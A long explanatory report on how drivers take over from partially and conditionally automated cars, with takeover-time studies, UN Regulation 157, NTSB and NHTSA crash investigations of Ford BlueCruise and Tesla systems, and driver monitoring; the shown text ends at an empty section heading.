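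Ford found several of these problems before it sold hands-free driving. The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* (2026) reports that in confidential Ford research from 2018 and 2019, some drivers misunderstood features, some stopped watching the road and others did not respond to warnings. Ford says it improved the displays and messages before the launch and has found no sign of confusion among customers since. Its cars have cameras that track the driver's eyes. Data from those cameras, combined with recordings of crashes and near-crashes, could show how often drivers look at a stopped vehicle and still fail to brake for it.

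## What happens during a takeover

Drivers who intervene still need time to get full control of the car. In experiments, they typically start to steer or brake two to four seconds after a takeover request, and a few take much longer. Level 3 cars normally give their drivers notice, but Level 2 drivers often get none because they usually start the takeover themselves.

### From the request to steady driving

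Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway while its driver watches a film. The car detects roadworks it cannot handle, sounds a chime and displays a picture of hands on a steering wheel. The driver looks up, takes hold of the wheel and moves a foot to the pedals. They have to work out how fast the car is going, what is in the next lane and what caused the alert, and decide whether to brake or change lanes. After first steering or braking, they may need several more seconds to steady the car's speed and position.

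Researchers disagree about when the driver has taken over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, measures takeover time up to the driver's first deliberate input, generally defined as turning the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. Other researchers measure up to the moment the driver touches the wheel or presses a button. Two studies in the review found that the time drivers take to get into position changes little from one situation to another, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. Much of the variation in takeover time probably comes from how long drivers take to understand the situation and choose a response.

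A driver can take over quickly but badly. Braking hard before checking the mirror, for example, may endanger the car behind. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, therefore measured how quickly drivers took over separately from how well they did it. They gave 57 drivers a memory task during a simulated drive on a motorway with a 100 km/h limit. Each driver got nine takeover requests, each seven seconds before the car would have reached a crash blocking its lane, and had to change lanes to avoid it.

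Drivers who were more aware of their surroundings responded sooner. The more capable drivers felt relative to what the situation demanded, the better they generally steered around the crash and the more highly they rated their own takeovers. The takeover requests came only 30 to 60 seconds into each session, so the participants knew what to expect. Someone who has been reading for an hour might do worse.

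The researchers discarded 16 of the 513 takeovers because the driver took over too early or forgot to press the button that switched the car to manual. Forgetting the button is a mode error, because the driver starts steering while the automation is still on.

### How long drivers take

Average takeover times vary widely between experiments. Liang and colleagues cite a 2019 meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases by Zhang and colleagues, in which the study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72. Individual drivers vary even more, and a minority are very slow. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which non-urgent takeovers took 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

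An average can therefore be a poor guide to how much notice drivers need. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, young drivers in moderate traffic took an average of 3.3 seconds to steer or brake, with a standard deviation of 1.4 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal distribution, which is common for data with a long upper tail, one driver in 20 would take more than 6 seconds and about one in 45 would take more than 7.

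Manufacturers have reported much shorter times from road tests. Favarò and colleagues collected 1,143 takeovers from four companies, whose average takeover times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds. This is close to the lowest company average, so most of the cases must have come from the companies with the shortest times.

Liang's team presents this as a difference between real cars and simulators, but the drivers probably differed too. Companies usually employ trained test drivers to watch the road, while many simulator studies deliberately distract their participants. An average of 0.83 seconds is not much slower than the 0.66 seconds taken by drivers told to brake when they heard a klaxon, which suggests that the test drivers were ready to act. Companies may also have timed their takeovers differently. The road figures are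 a poor guide to how quickly an owner would put down a phone and start driving.

The next table shows how far a car travels in these times at a constant speed.

| Time | What it represents | Distance at 60 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 s | Shortest study mean | 12 m | 25 m |
| 1.14 s | Average in manufacturers' road tests | 19 m | 41 m |
| 2.72 s | Average of study means | 45 m | 98 m |
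| 7 s | Common notice period in experiments | 117 m | 253 m |
| 10 s | Notice under the UN rule for Level 3 | 167 m | 361 m |
| 19.79 s | Longest study mean | 330 m | 715 m |

A slow takeover is dangerous only when the car reaches the limit of its automation before the driver is ready. Until it reaches that limit, the automation can keep driving.

Heavy traffic delays drivers' responses more than a phone conversation does. Körber's participants took about 0.9 seconds longer to respond in heavy traffic than in light traffic, but only about 0.15 seconds longer when talking on the phone. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) also found that the situation mattered more than the distraction. In its simulator study, drivers made longer and more variable manoeuvres for pedestrians than for a crash ahead, while conversation and a memory task had smaller effects. These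 tasks left the drivers' eyes free, so the results may not apply to someone who is reading.

The type of signal makes a modest difference. Yoon and colleagues compared lights, sounds and vibrations while drivers talked on the phone. Drivers took about 2.5 seconds on average to respond to a single type of signal and 2.1 seconds to two together, and adding the third did not help. The standard deviation was about a second in each case, so response times varied far more between drivers than between signals.

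### How much notice to give

The time budget is the time between a takeover request and the point where the automation stops or reaches its limit. Gold, Clark, Shahini and Wu led experiments that compared several budgets. The last column of the table shows the budget minus the average takeover time.

| Experiment | Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold (2013) | 5 s | 2.10 s | 2.90 s |
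| | 7 s | 2.89 s | 4.11 s |
| Clark (2017) | 4.5 s | 2.07 s | 2.43 s |
| | 7.5 s | 1.91 s | 5.59 s |
| Shahini (2023) | 5 s | 2.05 s | 2.95 s |
| | 8 s | 2.45 s | 5.55 s |
| | 10 s | 2.60 s | 7.40 s |
| Wu (2024) | 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| | 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| | 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| | 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Drivers usually took a little longer to take over when they had more notice, but they still had most of the extra time left when they did. A longer takeover time can therefore mean that the driver looked around first. With very little notice, drivers tend to overreact.

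Liang and colleagues argue that too much notice can also make takeovers worse. A driver who gets a request 45 seconds early may look up, see nothing wrong and treat it as a false alarm. Even a driver who responds has to drive a stretch of road that the car could have handled. The review describes an inverted U, in which results improve steeply as notice increases and then slowly decline.

The evidence for the decline is weak. Liang's team did not fit the curve to data, and much of the predicted loss is in comfort and efficiency rather than safety. The review also lists the time budgets that researchers recommended after 11 experiments. In eight of them, they recommended the longest budget they had tested or an even longer one, so those experiments could not show where extra notice starts to do harm. Wan and Wu tested budgets of up to 60 seconds and considered 10 seconds acceptable, but older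 drivers in another study preferred 45 seconds to 15.

Liang's team propose that the car predict each driver's takeover time, from signs such as where the driver is looking, and add a buffer. In the experiments they compared, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budgets left a further 6.00 seconds on average. At 130 km/h, a car covers 312 m in those 8.65 seconds. It can give this much notice of a motorway exit that is on its map, but not of a broken-down van that its sensors first detect 150 m away.

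### What the UN rule requires

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets rules for Level 3 driving on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. It originally allowed speeds up to 60 km/h and has allowed up to 130 km/h since January 2023. It calls the takeover request a "transition demand" and sets out what the car must do and when.

| Time after the request | What the car does |
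|---|---|
| Immediately | Gives a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, stops films and other distractions on its own screens, and keeps driving |
| By 4 s | Makes the request more urgent and adds a signal the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary |
| 10 s at the earliest | Starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" if the driver has not taken over |

In the minimum risk manoeuvre, the car switches on its hazard lights and stops, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It can stop in its own lane or, if it can change lanes by itself, move to a safer place such as the hard shoulder. Any car that uses the system above 60 km/h must be able to do this, although traffic may still prevent it from leaving its lane. If the driver fails to respond and the car stops in a motorway lane, it is a hazard to the traffic behind.

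For events known in advance, such as an exit, the car must request a takeover early enough that it can stop before the event even if the driver never responds. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in 10 seconds and needs another 163 m to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so the request must come at least 524 m before the exit.

Unexpected obstacles leave less time for a takeover. A car approved for 130 km/h has to detect objects at least 150 m ahead, a distance it covers in 4.2 seconds. The rule therefore requires the car to be able to stop by itself behind a stationary vehicle, such as a broken-down van, and to keep operating while it waits for the driver. In many simulator studies, by contrast, the car will hit something unless the driver acts in time. The main exception to the 10-second minimum is a severe failure, when the car may start its minimum risk manoeuvre immediately.

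The regulation is also meant to prevent a gap in which nobody is steering. A driver who brakes without holding the wheel can slow the car, but the automation keeps steering and issues a takeover request. The automation switches off only when the driver is holding the wheel, although special arrangements apply to severe failures. During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel is enough to switch off the automation if the car also confirms that the driver is attentive.

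Once Level 3 is off, the car must not switch automatically to lane centring or adaptive cruise control. This removes one source of mode confusion. GlobalAutoRegs lists a later supplement that amends the wording on lane changes and on the system's status after a restart.

Few drivers can now buy a car that works this way. BMW offered its system from 2024 to mid-2026, according to Auto.cz's *BMW udělalo krok zpět od autonomní jízdy levelu 3*. Mercedes-Benz began selling Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022 and later raised its top speed from 60 to 95 km/h, but left it out of this year's updated S-Class and EQS. Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* reports that a 130 km/h successor has no release date. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), according to Jacobs's *Mercedes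 is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*.

Other carmakers plan to enter the market. General Motors plans to introduce its eyes-off system on the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). Volkswagen has started Level 3 tests in the Chinese city of Hefei and aims to deliver cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*).

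### When the driver starts the takeover

For now, most takeovers happen in Level 2 cars, which the driver can interrupt at any moment. Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system* describes a test drive in a Mercedes that was steering itself on a Californian highway. The Mercedes failed to detect a car approaching fast in the left lane and tried to move into its path without warning the reporter, who grabbed the wheel and met no resistance. Several other times, the Mercedes suddenly prompted the reporter to put hands on the wheel when there was no obvious danger.

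Wang and Zhou assembled 16,446 recordings of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 models of car. Each lasts 20 seconds and combines video of the road with data on the car's movement and the driver's inputs. About two thirds involve carmakers' own systems, and the rest involve openpilot, add-on software that can drive many ordinary cars under supervision. The recordings come from the researchers' cars in Tampa, Florida, and from volunteers who use openpilot equipment, so the participants may be more interested in the technology than most drivers.

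About 60% of the recordings showed routine takeovers, in which the driver was turning, changing lanes or stopping for something like a red light. Wang and Zhou excluded these and studied 6,206 takeovers in which the car was staying in its lane or following another vehicle.

In 65.6% of the takeovers where the driver braked or steered, they began to do so before the automation switched off. The typical lead was only 0.08 seconds, in which a car at 110 km/h travels 2.4 m. Many systems switch off when the driver brakes, so the braking comes first. In the other takeovers, the driver may have pressed a cancel button before braking, or the system may have switched off by itself.

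The time when the automation switches off is a poor substitute for the time of a takeover request, because it often marks the driver's response. The recordings also do not show when the driver first noticed the problem, so they cannot give a takeover time comparable to the 2.72-second average.

### Does the handoff make a conflict worse?

In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, Wang and Zhou found that the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after that moment than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off.

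Much of this decline would have happened even if control had passed instantly. If neither vehicle changes speed, the time to collision falls by one second every second. Wang and Zhou give the general formula:

rate of change of time to collision = −1 + s·b / c²

If s is the gap to the vehicle ahead, c is the closing speed and b is how much harder the car is braking than that vehicle, the time to collision starts to rise only when b exceeds c²/s. This is twice the deceleration needed to avoid hitting a vehicle moving at a steady speed.

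Suppose the gap is 30 m and the car is closing at 5 m/s, so the time to collision is 6 seconds. Braking at 0.42 m/s² would just avoid a collision, but the time to collision would rise immediately only if the driver braked at more than 0.83 m/s². If the driver brakes gently at 0.6 m/s², the time to collision falls to about 5.5 seconds over the next three seconds and then recovers, and the gap never drops below 9 m. This takeover is harmless, but it would count towards the 78.5%.

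Other results also suggest that the trouble usually started earlier. Wang and Zhou fitted a formula to how drivers braked after taking over:

braking = 3.21 × v^0.74 × s^−0.22 × looming

where v is the car's speed in metres per second and looming is the closing speed divided by the gap. At the same speed and gap, a driver faced with twice the looming brakes twice as hard. The researchers then used the formula, with a short delay, to simulate how a person would have driven during each second before a takeover.

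Drivers were more likely to take over when the car was closing on the vehicle ahead faster than the simulated person would have. For each extra 0.01 per second of looming, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter-second rose by about 20%. Adding this measure improved the researchers' predictions only slightly, and the result does not show what the drivers were thinking. But it fits a simple explanation, that drivers take over because the car brakes later than they would like.

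The handoff could still make matters worse. If the car is already braking and the driver cancels the automation with a button, the car loses that braking until the driver presses the pedal. After several minutes without touching the pedal, the driver may also brake too gently at first. Wang and Zhou state that they cannot tell from their recordings what would have happened if the automation had stayed on. To measure the effect of the handoff, researchers would need to compare similar conflicts in which the driver took over, the automation stayed on, or the driver had been in control all along. The 78.5% figure shows that danger often continues after a takeover, but it doesn't measure how much of that danger the takeover caused.

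Some of the recorded conflicts were serious. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers with small safety margins, sudden movements or strong reactions, and found that the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead in 323 of them. In 40% of those 323, the time to collision after the takeover fell below two seconds.

### Could emergency braking cover the gap?

Emergency braking normally stays on during a takeover at both Level 2 and Level 3. Under the United Nations rule for Level 3, switching off the automated driving must not switch off emergency braking, brake assist or stability control. While the automation is on, it must itself brake for an imminent collision. If the driver tries to take over during such an emergency, the car may delay the handoff until the danger has passed.

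Automatic emergency braking would not activate in most takeovers. Wang and Zhou found that the median shortest time to collision after the automation switched off was 8.7 seconds, among takeovers where they could measure it. Emergency systems typically activate only in the last second or two before a collision. In the rapid-closing cases the median was 2.5 seconds, which is much closer to that range.

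The faster a car is going, the less a late intervention can achieve. Suppose a driver takes over at 130 km/h behind a stationary van and does not brake. If emergency braking starts 1.5 seconds before impact, which would be just early enough to prevent the crash at 80 km/h, the car still hits the van at about 80 km/h. The braking removes more than 60% of the car's kinetic energy, but the crash could still be fatal.

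Brake assist may be more useful during a takeover, because the driver often brakes but not hard enough. Wang and Zhou suggest that cars should keep checking whether the driver needs this help after the automation switches off. The car would have to account for how hard the driver is already braking. If it reacted only to a falling time to collision, it would brake hard for the driver in the earlier example, who was handling the situation safely.

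The driver may also cancel emergency braking by accident. Steering can cancel it in some cars, and someone who has just grabbed the wheel may steer abruptly. Emergency braking also cannot keep a car in its lane if the driver takes over too late on a bend. Of the 749 takeovers that Wang and Zhou reviewed, 122 involved sharp curves.

Emergency braking is least dependable when it misses the same hazards as the system that was driving. In 97 of the 323 rapid-closing cases, the car's recorded data omitted a vehicle visible ahead in the video, included it late or did not match what the video showed. It is unclear from the recordings whether the fault lay in a sensor, the software or the logging, or whether emergency braking had better information.

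## Crash investigations of supervised driving systems

The most detailed accounts of fatal crashes with partial automation concern two Fords that hit stopped vehicles at almost 120 km/h in 2024. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked. Much less is public about most fatal crashes with Tesla's systems. The records often show that the system was on, but not what it detected or what the driver did.

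Two American agencies investigate crashes involving supervised driving systems. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable causes of individual crashes and recommends changes, but cannot enforce them. NHTSA, the regulator, looks for defects that affect whole fleets and can order recalls.

### Mountain View, 2018

In March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot was following another car on a motorway in Mountain View, California, with its cruise control set to 75 mph (121 km/h). It steered out of its lane into the paved wedge between the motorway and an exit ramp. With no car ahead, it sped up from 62 to 71 mph (100 to 114 km/h) and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver.

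The NTSB found that the car neither warned of the collision nor braked. It had detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds, and the driver had probably been playing a game on a phone. The board attributed the crash to Autopilot's steering and to the driver's distraction and over-reliance on the system. Tesla later settled with the driver's family for an undisclosed amount (Los Angeles Times, *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County*, 2024), so no court decided how to divide the blame.

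### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

Ford's partial automation system, BlueCruise, allows hands-free driving on approved motorways. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary* (2026) reconstructs two night-time crashes in which a Mustang Mach-E was operating hands-free. In San Antonio, Texas, the car hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E hit a car that had stopped behind a disabled Toyota Prius, killing the drivers of both stopped cars.

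| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at impact | 120 km/h (limit 113) | 117 km/h (limit 72, in roadworks) |
| What the car detected | Unknown, because a key module recorded nothing | A stationary vehicle, 0.4 s before impact |
| Alerts to watch the road | 29 s and 8 s before impact | 26 s before impact |
| Forward collision warning | Unknown; the driver recalled no alerts | Requested in the last 0.2 s, perhaps too late to sound |
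| Driver's gaze in the last 5 s | On the road for at most 0.4 s | Towards the road, but probably at a phone |
| Driver's braking or steering | None | None |
| Emergency braking | Switched on, but did not activate | Switched on, but did not activate |

The San Antonio driver was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road, but the car's camera showed him looking mostly at the screen. The Honda had been in clear view for about 400 m, or almost 12 seconds at that speed.

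Ford's driver monitoring gave an alert after five continuous seconds of looking away, but a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. The San Antonio driver's brief glances kept restarting it, and the system rated him attentive up to the crash. In Philadelphia, the system rated the driver attentive with high confidence. A photograph the car took two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object above the steering wheel, in line with the road.

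In the Philadelphia crash, the combined radar and camera data first showed a stationary vehicle in the car's path at a distance of 15 m. The software gave that detection a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and emergency braking required a 5.

The car's speed made the consequences of late detection worse. If the car had been travelling at the 72 km/h limit and had braked fully from 15 m away, it would have hit the stopped car at about 42 km/h. From its actual speed, the same braking would have slowed it only to about 100 km/h. Ford let drivers set the cruise control as much as 20 mph (32 km/h) above the speed limit, and the NTSB named Ford's weak control of speed as a contributing cause.

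Adaptive cruise control could not have helped in either crash. To avoid false braking for signs and bridges, Ford designed it so that above 65 mph (105 km/h) it would not slow for stationary vehicles that its sensors had never registered as moving. The owner's manual does not mention this limit, so a driver who has seen the car slow for a stopped vehicle at 100 km/h has no way of knowing that it won't do so at 110 km/h.

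That left emergency braking, and Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current radar and camera systems to respond reliably to a stationary vehicle in conditions like these. In practice, the driver was the only dependable protection. Skores (2026), in *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*, quotes Ford's reply to the findings, which said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures". This fits the crashes, since the cars were apparently working as Ford had designed them.

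### How much was the automation to blame?

The NTSB concluded that both drivers had relied too heavily on BlueCruise. In San Antonio it blamed distraction, probably by the navigation screen. In Philadelphia it blamed alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and probable phone use.

Over-reliance is the hardest of these causes to establish. People also crash while drunk or looking at screens in cars with no automation, and the records cannot show what these two drivers would have done if they had been steering themselves. The San Antonio driver declined an interview with the board. His long looks at the screen are consistent with over-reliance, but they do not show what he expected the car to do.

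Drivers ahead of the Fords had avoided the same stopped vehicles, so the hazards were avoidable, though not easily. In San Antonio, a woman controlling her own speed changed lanes in time. In Philadelphia, another driver swerved around the stopped cars but lost control and hit the barriers.

The stopped vehicles contributed too. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit, which may be why he had stopped. The woman who avoided him remembered the Honda having no lights on, but police video and a stretched bulb filament indicated that at least some were on.

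The Philadelphia driver was charged with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to WTOP News' *Systems that allow drivers to take their hands off the wheel* (2026). NHTSA opened its own investigation, which covers Mach-Es from model years 2021 to 2024, according to The Truth About Cars' *NTSB, NHTSA Investigating Ford BlueCruise Fatal Crashes*.

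### Tesla's cameras in fog and glare

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is partial automation that also works on city streets. It relies only on cameras, and fog, dust or low sun can impair their view. Tesla therefore added software meant to detect when this happens and warn the driver.

NHTSA is investigating whether that software works. It opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 and upgraded it in March 2026 to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers 3,203,754 cars, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

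NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect that its view was impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency described further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

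A warning that late is of little use. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h in fog and a stopped vehicle becomes visible 60 m ahead. Stopping under full braking takes 43 m, which leaves the driver 0.6 seconds to react. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond to a surprise needs the warning before the stopped vehicle comes into view, so the software has to react to the fog itself.

Drivers can see the fog themselves and must supervise the car even without a warning. But they cannot tell how much the cameras still detect. If the car keeps its speed and its display looks normal, they may reasonably take that as a sign that the system still works in these conditions.

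Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash itself. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asked how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility, to alert the driver and to switch off. It also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. Another question, about the trade-off between false alarms and missed hazards, was what Tesla gave up when it reduced unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

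Some of NHTSA's requests concern what drivers have been led to expect. The agency lists 15 public statements, including Elon Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions" and a Tesla post about driving in whiteouts, and asks whether each is accurate. Drivers who believe such claims may watch the road less closely in fog, when the cameras work least well.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, 2026. The defect is still only alleged, and NHTSA could close the case without a recall.

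### Traffic violations

In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation, PE25012, into how FSD drives when visibility is good. It covers 2.88 million cars. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, cites 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the technology, leading to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries. A timeline of regulators' actions published by Digital Trends after a crash in October 2026 lists no recall from either investigation.

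Traffic violations are hard for a supervising driver to catch in time because the first sign of trouble is that the car has not done something. Suppose a car travelling at 60 km/h normally brakes for a red light at 3 m/s². It would start braking about 46 m before the line. If it doesn't, the driver can still stop in time, but must start full braking within the next 1.9 seconds. A driver who waits one second to see whether the car is braking late has used more than half of that time.

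### A house in Texas

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 went straight through a junction where its road ended in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police that he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

The NTSB's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), found from the car's data that the driver had engaged FSD but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was traveling at more than 70 mph (113 km/h) on a street with a 30 mph (48 km/h) limit. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Tesla's head of AI had given much the same account within days, adding that the pedal was still down after the crash. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on July 1, according to the local news site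 Covering Katy.

The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause, although The Next Web's summary states that the board blamed the driver rather than FSD. The board's finding that the driver pressed the accelerator makes it unlikely that FSD chose that speed, but it does not explain why he pressed it. He may have done so deliberately, mistaken it for the brake or lost consciousness with his foot on it. The board also has not explained what emergency braking did, although in many cars a fully pressed accelerator cancels it.

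### Teslas that stopped in traffic

In two other fatal crashes, the Tesla had stopped before it was hit. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how the news site Electrek matched them to reports Tesla had filed with NHTSA. On October 6, 2025, a Model 3 stopped in the centre lane of a Florida motorway, where a lorry knocked it into a second lorry. On October 31, another Model 3 stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, and a pickup hit it from behind. Both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports give the cars' speed as zero and confirm that a driver-assistance system was engaged.

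The public does not know why the cars stopped in these two crashes, because Tesla had the description of events redacted as confidential business information, whereas what the driver did with the pedal in the Katy crash is public.

The cars could have stopped because of a false activation, a breakdown, or a system responding to a driver who had fallen asleep or become ill. Ford's BlueCruise, for example, slows the car to 10 km/h or stops it if the driver ignores repeated alerts to look at the road. The remedy would depend on the cause. A false activation would suggest a problem with the sensors or software, while after a deliberate stop in a live lane, investigators would need to consider whether the car should have tried to reach the hard shoulder.

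Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a Tesla that crossed the median of a New Jersey road and killed a man. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report three more fatal crashes. Tesla reported that a supervised driving system was engaged in all four crashes, which is a good reason to investigate but does not establish that the system caused them.

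### Asleep in Fairfield

Just before midnight on October 13, 2026, a Tesla drove at highway speed past cones, flares and flashing lights into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*.

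The Fairfield driver's statement is the main evidence that FSD was driving. Digital Trends notes that investigators have not independently confirmed it, and that the California Highway Patrol has not released the car's model or software version. The Katy crash is a reason for caution, because that driver's account left out an override that the data later showed. If the Fairfield driver is right, investigators will need to determine why the car did not respond to the closure and whether its cabin camera detected that he was asleep. The authorities had not announced any charges in mid-October, according to Sukheja's *California man crashes into police car after falling asleep*.

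The crash resembles the 11 that NHTSA began investigating in August 2021, in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit vehicles at emergency scenes. Tesla recalled about 2.03 million cars in December 2023, although it disagreed with NHTSA's view that Autopilot's controls did too little to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more prominent alerts and more checks on drivers. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, because cars that had it were still crashing.

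### Who is responsible?

Tesla holds that the driver is responsible whenever its supervised systems are on. It states on its website that the features require active supervision and "do not make the vehicle autonomous". The California Highway Patrol took a similar view after the Fairfield crash, and prosecutors in Texas and Pennsylvania have charged drivers.

In August 2025, a civil jury in Florida found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal 2019 crash in which Autopilot was on. A federal judge upheld the verdict of about $243 million in February 2026. That sum is far more than a third of the victims' losses because most of it was punitive damages.

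Tesla argued that the driver was solely to blame because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control, while searching for a phone he had dropped. The jury assigned most of the fault to him but still held Tesla partly liable. An override may therefore not protect a carmaker from all liability if jurors believe the carmaker's design or marketing encouraged the driver to stop watching the road. Another jury could decide differently, particularly in a case involving a different system and a driver who pressed the accelerator to the floor on a residential street.

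Juries assign these percentages to decide who should pay for one crash, while the NTSB determines probable causes to try to identify changes that would prevent others. In both Ford crashes, the NTSB listed the driver's failure to respond to the stopped vehicles first in its probable cause, but it still asked Ford to change BlueCruise and its driver monitoring.

### What the public record leaves out

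Since 2021, NHTSA has required carmakers to report a crash if partial automation was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The crash must also have involved a death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment or a vehicle that had to be towed. A crash may therefore have to be reported even if the driver switched the system off 20 seconds earlier.

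Carmakers can report only the crashes they know about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB called. Ford filed 35 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, and only two listed its cars' wireless data as the source. A company whose cars automatically report every airbag deployment would file more reports, even if its cars crashed no more often.

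Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data had prevented it from consistently identifying all crashes with FSD, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. Jalopnik mentions a separate NHTSA inquiry into late crash reports.

Redactions hide much of what Tesla does report. Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on NHTSA's page for the visibility investigation were either fully redacted or requests for redaction. In the reports on the two stopped Teslas, the company also withheld the software version and whether the car was somewhere the system was designed to work. Outsiders cannot tell whether a later update fixed the problem without knowing the version. NHTSA can see the redacted information, so its investigators may already know why those cars stopped.

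No one can calculate a crash rate from the crash reports without knowing how far people drive with each system on. Condon counts 46 special investigations by NHTSA over a decade into crashes involving Tesla's systems, with deaths in more than a dozen. That record would be poor if people had driven ten million kilometres with the systems on, but it could be good if they had driven ten billion.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024. The agency did not ask for the distance driven in fog or glare, so even a complete answer would not show whether nine crashes in those conditions reflect a serious weakness in the system or a very large distance driven in such conditions.

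The NTSB wants NHTSA to require partly automated cars to record when the system was on, what alerts it gave and any faults, and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. No federal rule requires this now. In San Antonio, the module that should have recorded whether the car detected the Honda saved no data from the crash, possibly because it lost power on impact.

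## Monitoring drivers and warning them

A driver-monitoring system checks where the driver is looking and whether their hands are on the wheel. If the driver looks away or lets go for several seconds, the car warns them. If the driver ignores repeated warnings, the car slows down or stops. The system can detect that a driver is reading a phone, but not whether a driver who is watching the road knows when to step in.

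### What the sensors can measure

No car on the market can determine what its driver is thinking (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*). Monitoring systems therefore have to infer attention from behaviour, and each kind of sensor misses something.

| What the car senses | What this shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steering torque | The driver is turning or resisting the wheel | A hand resting still on the wheel |
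| Touch on the wheel | A hand is in place | Eyes on a phone |
| Direction of the head | The driver is facing the road | Eyes turned down towards the lap |
| Direction of gaze | The driver's eyes are pointing at the road | Thoughts elsewhere, or a wrong idea of what the car will do |
| Eyelids | The driver's eyes are open, or closing for longer as the driver gets sleepy | Distraction in someone who is wide awake |

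The 2020 Tesla Model 3 that Mueller's team studied monitored drivers only by measuring torque on the steering wheel. It registered a hand only when the driver moved the wheel, so someone holding it still on a straight road could get a reminder even while watching the traffic closely.

Gaze is a more direct measure of attention, but cameras also make mistakes. Before the Philadelphia crash, Ford's system classified the driver as attentive while she was probably looking at a phone held in line with the road. Some drivers also deliberately evade monitoring.

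### From the first alert to a stop

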